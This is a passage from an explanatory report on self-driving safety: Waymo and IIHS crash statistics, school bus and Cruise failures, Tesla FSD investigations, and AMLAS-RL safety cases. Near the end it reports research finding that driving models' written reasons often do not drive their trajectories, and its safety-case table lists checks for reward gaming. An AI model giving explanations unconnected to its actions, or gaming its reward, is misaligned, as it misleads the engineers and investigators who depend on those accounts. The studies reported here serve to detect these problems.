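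A separate onboard layer checks every path before the car follows it. Unlike SafetyNet's hand-written checks, this layer is "AI-based", according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). It enforces physical limits and traffic laws using techniques that include reinforcement learning. Waymo also calls the layer independent, but in the company's 2025 description, the World Decoder produces signals used to validate paths. At least some of the layer's information therefore seems to come from the same model as the plans. Waymo hasn't published enough to show that engineers can verify this layer more easily than the planner.

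Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that relying on a single end-to-end system, as some competitors do, introduces risks (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Tesla is the best known of these competitors. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, but the concern about unchecked outputs is reasonable.

The cars can also request help from a person. In *remote assistance*, someone in an office answers a question or gives advice, but the car still does the driving. Waymo's safety record therefore reflects the whole service, including its sensors, planner, checker and office staff.

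### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes its crash counts and compares them with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo reports through June 2026. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals, which treat the crashes as independent and the human rate as exact.

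| Outcome | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

The crash rates for human drivers come from police records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. It also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and raises the human injury rate to match. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

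The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected, and 7 involving pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, and these make up almost half of all their injury crashes.

The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied the same methods to 56.7 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), intersection crashes showed the largest reduction in that study too. Most of its authors have also written other Waymo safety papers, so an outside comparison is valuable.

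The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research organisation, released the study *Rise of the machines* in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 crash reports that companies had filed with the federal government between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and events that weren't really crashes, which left 736. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They judged that only 22% of the 736 crashes met or might have met that standard.

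Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles. Their crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate. Random variation in a count of 64 crashes means the reduction could be roughly 59% to 75%, and the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count adds further uncertainty. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, based on a small sample.

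The San Francisco figure is very different from Waymo's own, a 90% reduction in injury crashes there. The two studies counted different outcomes over different periods. They also used different benchmarks. IIHS used the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the streets its cars use. If those streets are more dangerous than the rest of the urban area, the IIHS comparison understates Waymo's safety.

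Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often. The lower rate of being hit from behind is good evidence that, on city streets, Waymo's cars don't often cause rear-end crashes by braking unnecessarily.

### What the comparison leaves out

The human average includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers. Fitzgerald (2026), writing for Streetsblog, argues that this is too low a standard and that public transport saves more lives. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. Insurance data partly address Fitzgerald's objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer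 bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. Waymo's use of newer vehicles therefore explains little of the difference.

The comparison has other gaps that are harder to fill. It doesn't adjust for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night, and it includes little or no driving in snow. Some Waymo cars drive empty between trips, so they have no occupants to injure, though this can't explain the similar reduction in airbag deployments. Quartz (2026) reports criticism that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. That limit is acceptable in a safety case that covers only those roads.

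The data also don't show how much of the improvement comes from the learned planner. Waymo's cars have sensors that cover every direction and never have a drunk driver, and the company doesn't publish results for the same cars with a rule-based planner. A learned planner can evidently be part of a service that crashes less than people do. IIHS points out that other companies don't have to disclose their mileage, so researchers can't calculate the same rates for them.

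### How many miles it takes to show that fatal crashes are rare

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. The calculation behind this is short. Suppose fatal crashes occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of having none in n miles is:

P(no events) = e^(−rn)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing no events. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives rn = 3.0, so the bound is r = 3/n.

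Waymo's clean record in Atlanta is weak evidence of safety because it covers so few miles. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company as saying that typical drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the miles its cars had driven there, while its cars had none. But drivers with the typical crash rate would also have a 30% chance of having none (e^(−1.2) ≈ 0.30). The upper bound on Waymo's rate is 3 crashes over that distance, two and a half times the human average. Its clean record in Los Angeles is much stronger evidence, because typical drivers would have had about ten serious crashes over the same miles by June 2026.

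*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives an American road death rate of 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles in recent years. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the reports up to December 2024, when Waymo had driven about 50 million miles. With no fatal crashes, the 95% upper bound on the rate for those miles is 3 ÷ 50 million, or 6 per 100 million, which is more than four times the human rate. The record up to then was therefore compatible with Waymo's cars being either much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers.

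The cars would need to drive about 224 million miles without a fatal crash to bring the bound down to the 2022 national rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles. One fatal crash would raise that to about 354 million. Showing that the cars cause deaths at no more than a fifth of the national rate would take 1.1 billion miles without a fatal crash, or more than five years at the 4 million miles a week that Waymo was driving in mid-2026. The national rate is also an imperfect benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads.

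The formula assumes a constant rate, but a software update can change the rate. Suppose a new release has driven 16 million miles in four weeks with no deaths. Without any assumption about its similarity to the old release, only the new miles count, and the upper bound is 19 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. In practice most of the software stays the same, so the old miles still provide some evidence about the new release, but the crash record isn't enough to determine how much.

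Waymo pools the crash data from all its software releases, arguing that splitting the miles would leave too few for each. It approves each new release using simulation and other tests, then uses the crash record to check whether the approval process works. This division is sensible, but confidence in the latest software therefore comes mainly from Waymo's internal tests. Faults that those tests miss can appear within weeks of an update, as happened with school buses in 2025.

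### Driving past stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began stopping for these buses but then driving on too early. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports of an incident in Atlanta (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

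NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The cars had a feature that made them move when they were blocking a "priority vehicle", such as a public bus or a school bus. The feature had not caused this problem until Waymo changed how its software predicted the intentions of other road users. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved to get out of the way.

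The new software was in wide use by mid-September. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and installed a correction in every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The corrected software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The formal recall on 10 December covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The cars had detected the bus and that they should stop for it, so this was mainly a failure of prediction and decision. It is less clear whether a learned component caused it. In Waymo's 2025 description, a learned model predicts what other road users will do, but the recall report doesn't specify whether the changed prediction method was learned or whether the priority feature was written by hand. A hand-written rule could have caused the same failure. "If you are blocking a bus, move" is an easy rule to write,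 and its author might not think of a bus that other vehicles must stay stopped for.

A simple hand-written check that refused any path past a school bus while its stop arm is out could also have prevented the fault. Waymo's checking layer is supposed to enforce traffic laws, and the recall report doesn't explain why the layer let these paths through. The fault also supports the systems-theoretic approach that Hobbs and colleagues used for Have Leash, because the danger came from an interaction between two parts of the software. An engineer testing the predictor alone might well have found that it had improved.

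### Whether the correction worked

Waymo's school bus violations continued. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving in Austin when children were being picked up or dropped off, as the school district had requested. The district had documented 19 incidents by then. In one of them, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

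The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, examined a later case. According to its report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for an oncoming school bus on the morning of 12 January 2026. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus illegally, including one that followed the Waymo.

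The agent made the immediate mistake, but Waymo's designers had also decided that one remote agent's answer could release a car that was already waiting safely. Waiting for a school bus takes about a minute, and driving past it can kill a child, so the car should need stronger evidence to move than to stay stopped. The designers could have required the agent's answer to agree with the car's own detection of the lights and stop arm. The preliminary report doesn't include the software's assessment of the bus before the car contacted the agent. Like the 2025 fault, this one could occur in a system with no learned components.

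Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March 2026, and the NTSB added the incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370. In November 2026 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a *recall query* covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had fixed the defect. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes NHTSA's statement that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when the correction was complete. Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026).

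The correction didn't end the violations, but it may have made them rarer. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, while the cars had been driving with the correction for almost a year when the query opened. Most of the incidents could therefore have come after the correction even if the weekly number had fallen sharply. Determining whether violations became rarer would require the number of school buses the cars encountered in each period, which neither NHTSA nor Waymo has published.

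Both federal inquiries were still open in early December 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take one to two years and judged that the 2025 recall had not fully solved the problem.

### Floods, closed lanes and police officers

Other recalls in 2026 involved similar decisions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that detected a flooded lane on a higher-speed road but might only slow down when they should have stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (July 2026) covers cars driving at speed through freeway construction zones.

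In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways. Three cars had driven into closed construction areas and another had tried to get past a police car holding back traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Days later the company issued two more recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo was still developing a remedy, and the other concerns places where people direct traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that some cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals and that the recalls covered all 4,488 of the company's vehicles.

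In August, Waymo had given a police officer's hand signals as an example of a scene that its vision-language model helps to interpret. The recall suggests that the model's help wasn't reliable enough, but published accounts don't identify which component failed. A car might misread the gesture, or read it correctly and then give too much weight to a green light. Only the second error would be the planner's fault. Hand-written rules would probably handle the variety of human gestures worse than a learned model would, but a rule such as "never enter a closed lane" is much easier to write, and would work if the car can tell that the lane is closed.

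Since Waymo's crash comparison leaves out freeways, the 95% reduction in serious crashes is no evidence about how safely the cars drive there.

The traffic code doesn't settle how cautiously a car should drive where a child might be hidden from view. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) notes that it was drop-off time and that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. The car couldn't have detected a child hidden behind the SUV, so the important decision was the planner's earlier choice of speed for that street. RSS's developers thought it too defensive to allow for somebody behind every obstacle, but that may be the right way to drive outside a school at drop-off time.

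### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Waymo cars froze and blocked traffic, according to a Bloomberg headline. Waymo said a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask remote assistance to confirm this first. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the power cut led to so many requests at once that some cars waited a long time for an answer and added to the congestion.

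The cars had apparently recognised the dark signals, and each request was reasonable by itself. The problem was that hundreds of cars were sending the same kind of request to one office. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 80 a minute. On an ordinary day with 20 requests a minute, waits are short. If a power cut raises the number to 120, the queue grows by 40 every minute, and after ten minutes a new request has to wait five minutes. A simulation of one car at one dark signal would not show this delay, even in closed loop, because the queue forms only when many cars send requests at once.

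Waymo did not attribute the delays to a learned component, and a hand-written rule to stop and request help when a situation is unclear would have produced the same queue of requests. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but it also means the cars must make more decisions correctly without help.

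### The Cruise collision

The worst of these decisions involved a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, which Teoh and colleagues say probably injured her further. They say this collision and one in 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, were each enough to shut down a driverless programme.

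In January 2024, Cruise published a technical review of the collision by the engineering firm Exponent. The review and Cruise's recall filing, which covered 950 cars, make it possible to separate the car's perception failures from its other mistakes. The car had detected the pedestrian before the collision. Afterwards it briefly detected her legs, which were visible to one of its cameras, but didn't identify them as part of a person or keep track of them. It also wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car.

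The software then chose to pull over. It was designed to keep the car still after some collisions and move it out of the traffic lane after others, and it treated a side impact as a reason to move. Clearing the lane is sensible after a scrape between two cars, but it is a bad default when the software hasn't identified what the car hit, because dragging a person is far worse than blocking a lane. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the car should move only when the probability that nobody is underneath is above 99.99%.

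Correcting either mistake would have prevented the dragging. The car would presumably have stayed where it was if it had detected that it had run over a person. Staying still after any impact until a human had checked would also have kept its error about the pedestrian from causing further harm. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have been aware of some kind of impact and would have found out what it was before driving on.

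Learned models probably did much of the perception, as in most such cars, but no public evidence shows that a learned planner chose to pull over. The recall filing describes a fixed response to a type of collision, like a rule engineers would write by hand, and Cruise's remedy made the car stay still in more of these situations. A better rule could have used information the car already had to keep it from moving when a pedestrian just ahead disappeared from view at the moment of an impact.

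## End-to-end driving systems with no separate planner

The Cruise software identified objects, classified the impact and chose a response in separate steps, so engineers could later tell which steps had gone wrong. An end-to-end system may have no separate steps between the camera images and the *trajectory*, the car's planned position at each moment of the next few seconds.

On the street with the parked van, a modular system would list the cyclist's position and speed before its planner chose what to do. A fully end-to-end model may represent the cyclist only as a pattern of activity across many artificial neurons, so engineers have no list to check for missing objects. They also can't give the planner perfect information, as nuPlan does, or replace the planner and keep the perception, as Look did with UniAD. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) concludes that the only option is to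 test the whole system. If the car hits the cyclist, engineers may be unable to tell whether it failed to detect the cyclist or made a bad decision.

### Tesla, Wayve and Alpamayo

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is the best-known example. Tesla said that version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with a single neural network. The software relies entirely on cameras, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021.

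Tesla's customers use FSD (Supervised), which requires a driver to watch the road. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states that it "does not make the vehicle autonomous". Tesla's robotaxis use largely the same architecture, according to an earnings call summary in StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025).

FSD has some readable outputs, such as the nearby vehicles and traffic lights shown on the car's screen. But one part of the network could correctly identify a red light for the display while another part calculates a trajectory as if the light were green.

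Wayve, a London company, adds language to an end-to-end model. Its LINGO-2, which it demonstrated on public roads in 2024, generates a commentary on the driving along with the trajectory. NVIDIA's Alpamayo generates a reason before the trajectory. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes the process:

1. A vision-language model receives images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt.
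2. It generates a short explanation, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side."
3. A second network, the action expert, refines random noise into a trajectory, as diffusion planners do. It has access to the first model's internal data about the images, the motion and the explanation.

To train the action expert, engineers take a recorded action a and some random noise ε, and mix them:

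z = (1 − t)ε + ta

Here t is a random number between 0 and 1. The expert learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded action. In use, it starts with pure noise and follows the directions it predicts until it reaches a trajectory. This training rewards accurate trajectories, whether the expert bases them on the explanation or only on the images and motion.

### Arguments for training everything together

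In a modular system, the planner works from a list of objects, which omits some of the information in the images. The list might give a cyclist's position, size and speed but not a glance over the shoulder, unless someone anticipated that the planner would need it. An end-to-end model can learn to use anything in the images. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) gives this reduced loss of information as a benefit of joint training.

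Joint training also focuses perception on what matters for driving. A separately trained detector might receive the same penalty for missing a car parked behind a fence as for missing a cyclist on the road ahead. In an end-to-end model, missing the cyclist brings a larger penalty because it changes the planned trajectory.

The training data is also cheaper, because nobody has to label the correct output of every module. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) acknowledge this advantage in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, even though they criticize the approach. A company with millions of cars on the road can collect images and the paths its customers drove, and more data should cover more situations.

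However, more data doesn't automatically cover the most important situations. Recordings of good drivers contain few recoveries from mistakes, and according to *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, they rarely show that a slightly different path would have been dangerous. A trajectory half a metre from the human driver's may be harmless on an empty road but hit a cyclist if one is nearby.

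### Mobileye's argument about rare failures

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who later helped develop RSS at Mobileye, argue that end-to-end systems need far too much data to become reliable enough for driving. Mobileye sells competing systems, but the argument is mathematical, so readers can check it.

Suppose a system may fail in at most a fraction ε of situations, and engineers want to tell a system that meets this target from one that fails twice as often. The worse system fails on average once in 1/(2ε) examples, so with far fewer examples, engineers would probably see no failures from either. If ε is one in a billion, they need at least about 500 million examples for testing, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect training to take several orders of magnitude more.

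They argue that a modular system can avoid this because some failures require several things to go wrong at once. For example, a car might hit another vehicle only if its camera and its radar both miss it. Call these events z₁ to z\_T, and suppose that the earlier events make each later one at most c times as likely as usual. Then:

P(all T events) ≤ c^T × P(z₁) × … × P(z\_T)

If three events each have a probability of one in a million, and c is 1.1, the probability of all three together is at most about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Engineers could use the paper's bound to establish this with 95% confidence from about 16 million examples in which none of the events occurred. Testing for the combined failure directly would take more than 2 × 10¹⁸ examples.

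Finally, they add up the probabilities for all the modules:

P(system fails) ≤ 2 × (sum of the modules' failure probabilities) + P(system fails although every module works)

They assume that the last term is close to zero, and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example of what it covers.

The part of the argument about testing is correct, and it applies to any system that engineers test only as a whole, including a modular one. But far more data is available now than in 2016. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) reports Tesla's figure of more than 10 billion miles driven with FSD by May 2026. At the 2022 American fatality rate, human drivers would have caused about 134 deaths over that distance, so engineers can measure even the rate of fatal crashes with a fleet this size. Those miles were driven with many versions of the software, though, and a human supervised nearly all of them.

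The advantage of a modular system depends mainly on c, the chance that two sensors fail together divided by what that chance would be if their failures were independent. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one vehicle in a million, but half of each sensor's misses happen in storms that make both fail. The chance of both missing a vehicle is then one in two million instead of one in a trillion, so c is 500,000. To confirm that c is only 1.1, which would mean the failures are nearly independent, engineers would need about 2.7 million cases where one sensor failed and the other didn't. Each case would take about a million examples to find, so they would need about 2.7 trillion examples unless they had some other good reason to believe that the failures are nearly independent.

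One such reason, from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, is that a vehicle in a dangerous position is usually close and therefore easy to detect. This is probably true on average, but the exceptions matter. In a group of low-visibility crashes that NHTSA examined, Tesla's software had lost track of a vehicle in its path or never detected it. The Cruise car failed to keep track of a pedestrian who was underneath it. The Tesla crashes support the case for a second kind of sensor, since radar can work in glare that blinds a camera.

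The last term in their formula isn't negligible either. Waymo's school bus fault, for example, came from an interaction between two parts of the software that might each have passed their own tests.

The argument therefore supports independent safeguards more than it supports modules. A system that pairs an end-to-end model with an independent checker also fails only when both go wrong. In a supervised Tesla, the driver is the checker, so the car usually crashes only if the software makes a mistake and the driver doesn't correct it. But these failures aren't independent if the software does things that drivers don't expect.

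### The investigation into traffic violations

NHTSA opened an investigation into exactly this problem on 7 October 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. It lists 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. The reports mostly describe two kinds of behaviour:

- **Red lights.** Six crash reports describe a Tesla driving into a junction against a red light and colliding with other vehicles. Four of these crashes caused injuries. Another 18 complaints and one media report describe cars that failed to stop, failed to stay stopped or displayed the wrong signal.
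- **Wrong side of the road.** Two crash reports, 18 complaints and two media reports describe cars that entered oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn into a road the wrong way.

Other reports describe cars going straight from turn-only lanes or turning from lanes meant for going straight. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the problem might be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to address it there.

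FSD requires a fully attentive driver, who is legally responsible for obeying traffic laws. NHTSA is therefore focusing on whether some manoeuvres are so unexpected that they "forestall the driver's supervision". At least some cars stopped completely at a red light and then drove into the junction, which a driver who had watched the car stop would have little reason to expect.

Sina reports that investigators concluded from these cases that the software had seen the light but made a bad decision. NHTSA's opening document contains no such conclusion, and the facts allow several explanations. The software might have stopped for the red light and then misread it as green, or it might have responded to a green light for another lane. It might also have detected the red light throughout and still produced a trajectory into the junction.

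In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for data that could distinguish between these possibilities. By then NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports, and had added violations at railway crossings to its investigation. For each crash, Tesla had to provide a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, with separate entries for how the system classified the signals and what movement it planned. If the timeline shows that the software classified a red light as green, perception is the likely cause. If the software classified the light as red, the cause is less certain, because the classification may come from a part of the network that had little effect on the trajectory.

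Tesla's search for similar incidents returned so many irrelevant records that 8,313 still needed manual review in January 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) moved the deadline for most of the answers to 23 February. According to Sina, the investigation was still a preliminary evaluation, the earliest stage, at the start of September 2026 and had not led to a recall.

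A separate investigation into crashes in glare, fog and dust is further along. NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026, a step it must complete before seeking a recall. The investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). NHTSA identified nine crashes in the preliminary stage, one of them fatal. The evidence in this case points more clearly to a perception problem, since the software often failed to detect that its cameras' view was degraded. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

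### Safety data on supervised and unsupervised Teslas

Tesla reports one major crash per 5.3 million miles with FSD (Supervised), according to Sina, and says this is better than the average for human drivers. Sina reports that critics mainly object that people use FSD disproportionately on easy roads such as motorways.

The choice of roads alone could make a driving system look much safer than human drivers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans crash once per million miles in cities and once per four million on motorways, and do 60% of their driving in cities. Their overall rate is 0.7 crashes per million miles. A system that crashes at the same rates as humans on each kind of road, but drives only 20% of its miles in cities, would have an overall rate of 0.4, which is 43% lower.

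The figure also measures the driver and the software together. If the software made a potentially serious mistake every 10,000 miles and drivers corrected all but one in 500, there would be a serious crash every 5 million miles. Software that would be very dangerous on its own could therefore have a record like Tesla's with a driver supervising.

Tesla told NHTSA that it had been unable to identify crashes consistently because of limitations in its data and labelling. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting of crashes in the low-visibility investigation.

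Individual crash reports can show that a driver-assistance system was on without showing that it caused the crash. In September 2026, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla's data confirmed its driver assistance was on when a Model 3 killed an 82-year-old man in New Jersey. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) found three more such cases in partly redacted federal records. After a fatal crash in Texas, however, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot, Tesla's other driver-assistance system, by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

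There is much less evidence on unsupervised driving. After starting its robotaxi service in Austin, Tesla launched unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston in April 2026, according to its *Q1 2026 Update* (2026). On its earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, the company said its robotaxis had driven 250,000 miles in Austin, with safety staff still in the cars. Even with no injury crashes over that distance, the true injury rate could still be about three times the human rate in Waymo's comparison.

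Tesla doesn't disclose the size of its robotaxi fleet. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that NHTSA estimated it at about 1,000 vehicles in October 2026, though community trackers had counted only a few dozen active cars in June. NHTSA made the estimate while reviewing a petition about speeding in school zones. The agency had counted four incidents and no crashes, and it has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate. Without reliable mileage, it's unclear whether a small number of incidents reflects safe driving or limited driving.

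### Does written reasoning explain the driving?

When a driving system generates a reason for each action, that reason explains the action only if it helped to produce the trajectory. If the system outputs text saying that the car is slowing down for a pedestrian, engineers investigating a crash can check whether there was one, but that check doesn't show whether the stated reason affected the trajectory.

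Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this by changing the sentence and leaving the images alone. For example, they changed "nudge left" to "nudge right", then let the model calculate a new trajectory. Any change in wording might shift the trajectory slightly, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

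effect of the edit = (shift after the edit) − (shift after the paraphrase)

For comparison, they measured the shift when they blanked out the cameras. They also checked how often the unedited trajectory ended on the side named in the model's own sentence. The table gives results from 349 recorded driving events, with shifts averaged along the trajectory.

| Model | Decision rewritten | Text deleted | Cameras blanked | Went the stated way |
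|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 m | 0.005 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's trajectory usually matched its stated decision, but rewriting that decision affected the trajectory less than deleting the text did. The text may describe the driving accurately without causing it, because the same images and instructions can produce both. Telling a fourth model, ORION, to do the opposite had no more effect than giving it a paraphrase.

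Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to changes in meaning. Rewriting its decision had 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras and moved the end of the trajectory by about 2.1 metres, which could determine whether the car stops behind the cyclist or hits them. But the trajectory moved in the direction the new decision stated in only 46% of cases, about as often as if the direction had been chosen at random.

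The direction test is rough because it uses only the trajectory's endpoint. A car that nudges left around a lorry on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right. Alpamayo's sentences often describe small movements like this, so the test probably underestimates how often its trajectories matched them. Measuring movement relative to the lane would be fairer.

NVIDIA had used reinforcement learning to try to make Alpamayo's actions match its reasons, and *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that this improved consistency between the two by 37%. Manalu and colleagues say the R1 model they tested was trained without reinforcement learning, while version 1.5 was trained with it. Version 1.5 responded more strongly to all three kinds of edit that changed the meaning, so the extra training may have helped, but it did not go in the stated direction more often than R1 did.

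*CausalDriveBench* (2026) found an even weaker connection. It inserted reasons that called for emergency braking, turning or rapid acceleration in the same scene. The trajectories were nearly identical whenever the model had either camera images or the car's recent motion, and the inserted reasons had no measurable effect on Alpamayo-1.5 in any test. Manalu and colleagues edited sentences that the model itself had generated, which may explain why they found some effect.

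Ignoring a false reason can be safer. If someone changes the model's stated reason from "stop for the pedestrian" to "the path is clear" while the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should still stop. A model can therefore do badly on these tests and still drive well, but its stated reasons are then poor evidence of why it acted.

Investigators can test a model's explanation more directly by changing the images. Manalu and colleagues used editing software to remove the object cited in the explanation, then ran the model again. The new explanations no longer mentioned the object, but the trajectories didn't always follow them. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, yet the trajectory stayed almost the same. After a crash, engineers could run the recorded images with and without the cyclist. If the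 trajectory didn't change, the cyclist had little influence on it, even if the model's explanation cited the cyclist.

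## A safety case for a vehicle controlled by reinforcement learning

A safety case has to show that a vehicle is acceptably safe before it goes into service. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method, AMLAS, for building a safety case around a component trained by supervised learning, with a road-sign detector as the worked example. Imrie and colleagues, also at the University of York, adapted the method in 2025 to components trained by reinforcement learning and called their version AMLAS-RL. They tried it on a simulated delivery vehicle, which failed at its task of reaching a goal without spending too long in unsafe zones.

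### What changes at each stage

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims branching from it, and evidence at the ends. AMLAS provides a template for part of the tree for each of six stages of development, and engineers fill in the details. If a stage fails, they go back to an earlier one.

| Stage | Supervised learning (AMLAS) | Reinforcement learning (AMLAS-RL) |
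|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet | No change |
| 2. Requirements | They translate these into requirements on the model, such as a limit on missed signs | The two sets of requirements overlap, completely so if the policy controls the whole vehicle |
| 3. Data | They specify and collect datasets | They write a training plan, an internal test plan and an independent verification plan |
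| 4. Learning | They train several models and choose one | Much the same, but they also record the reward function |
| 5. Verification | A check on inputs the model has not met before | The check covers behaviour over whole missions and looks for reward gaming |
| 6. Deployment | They test the model in the system and log its errors | The log has to cover sequences of states |

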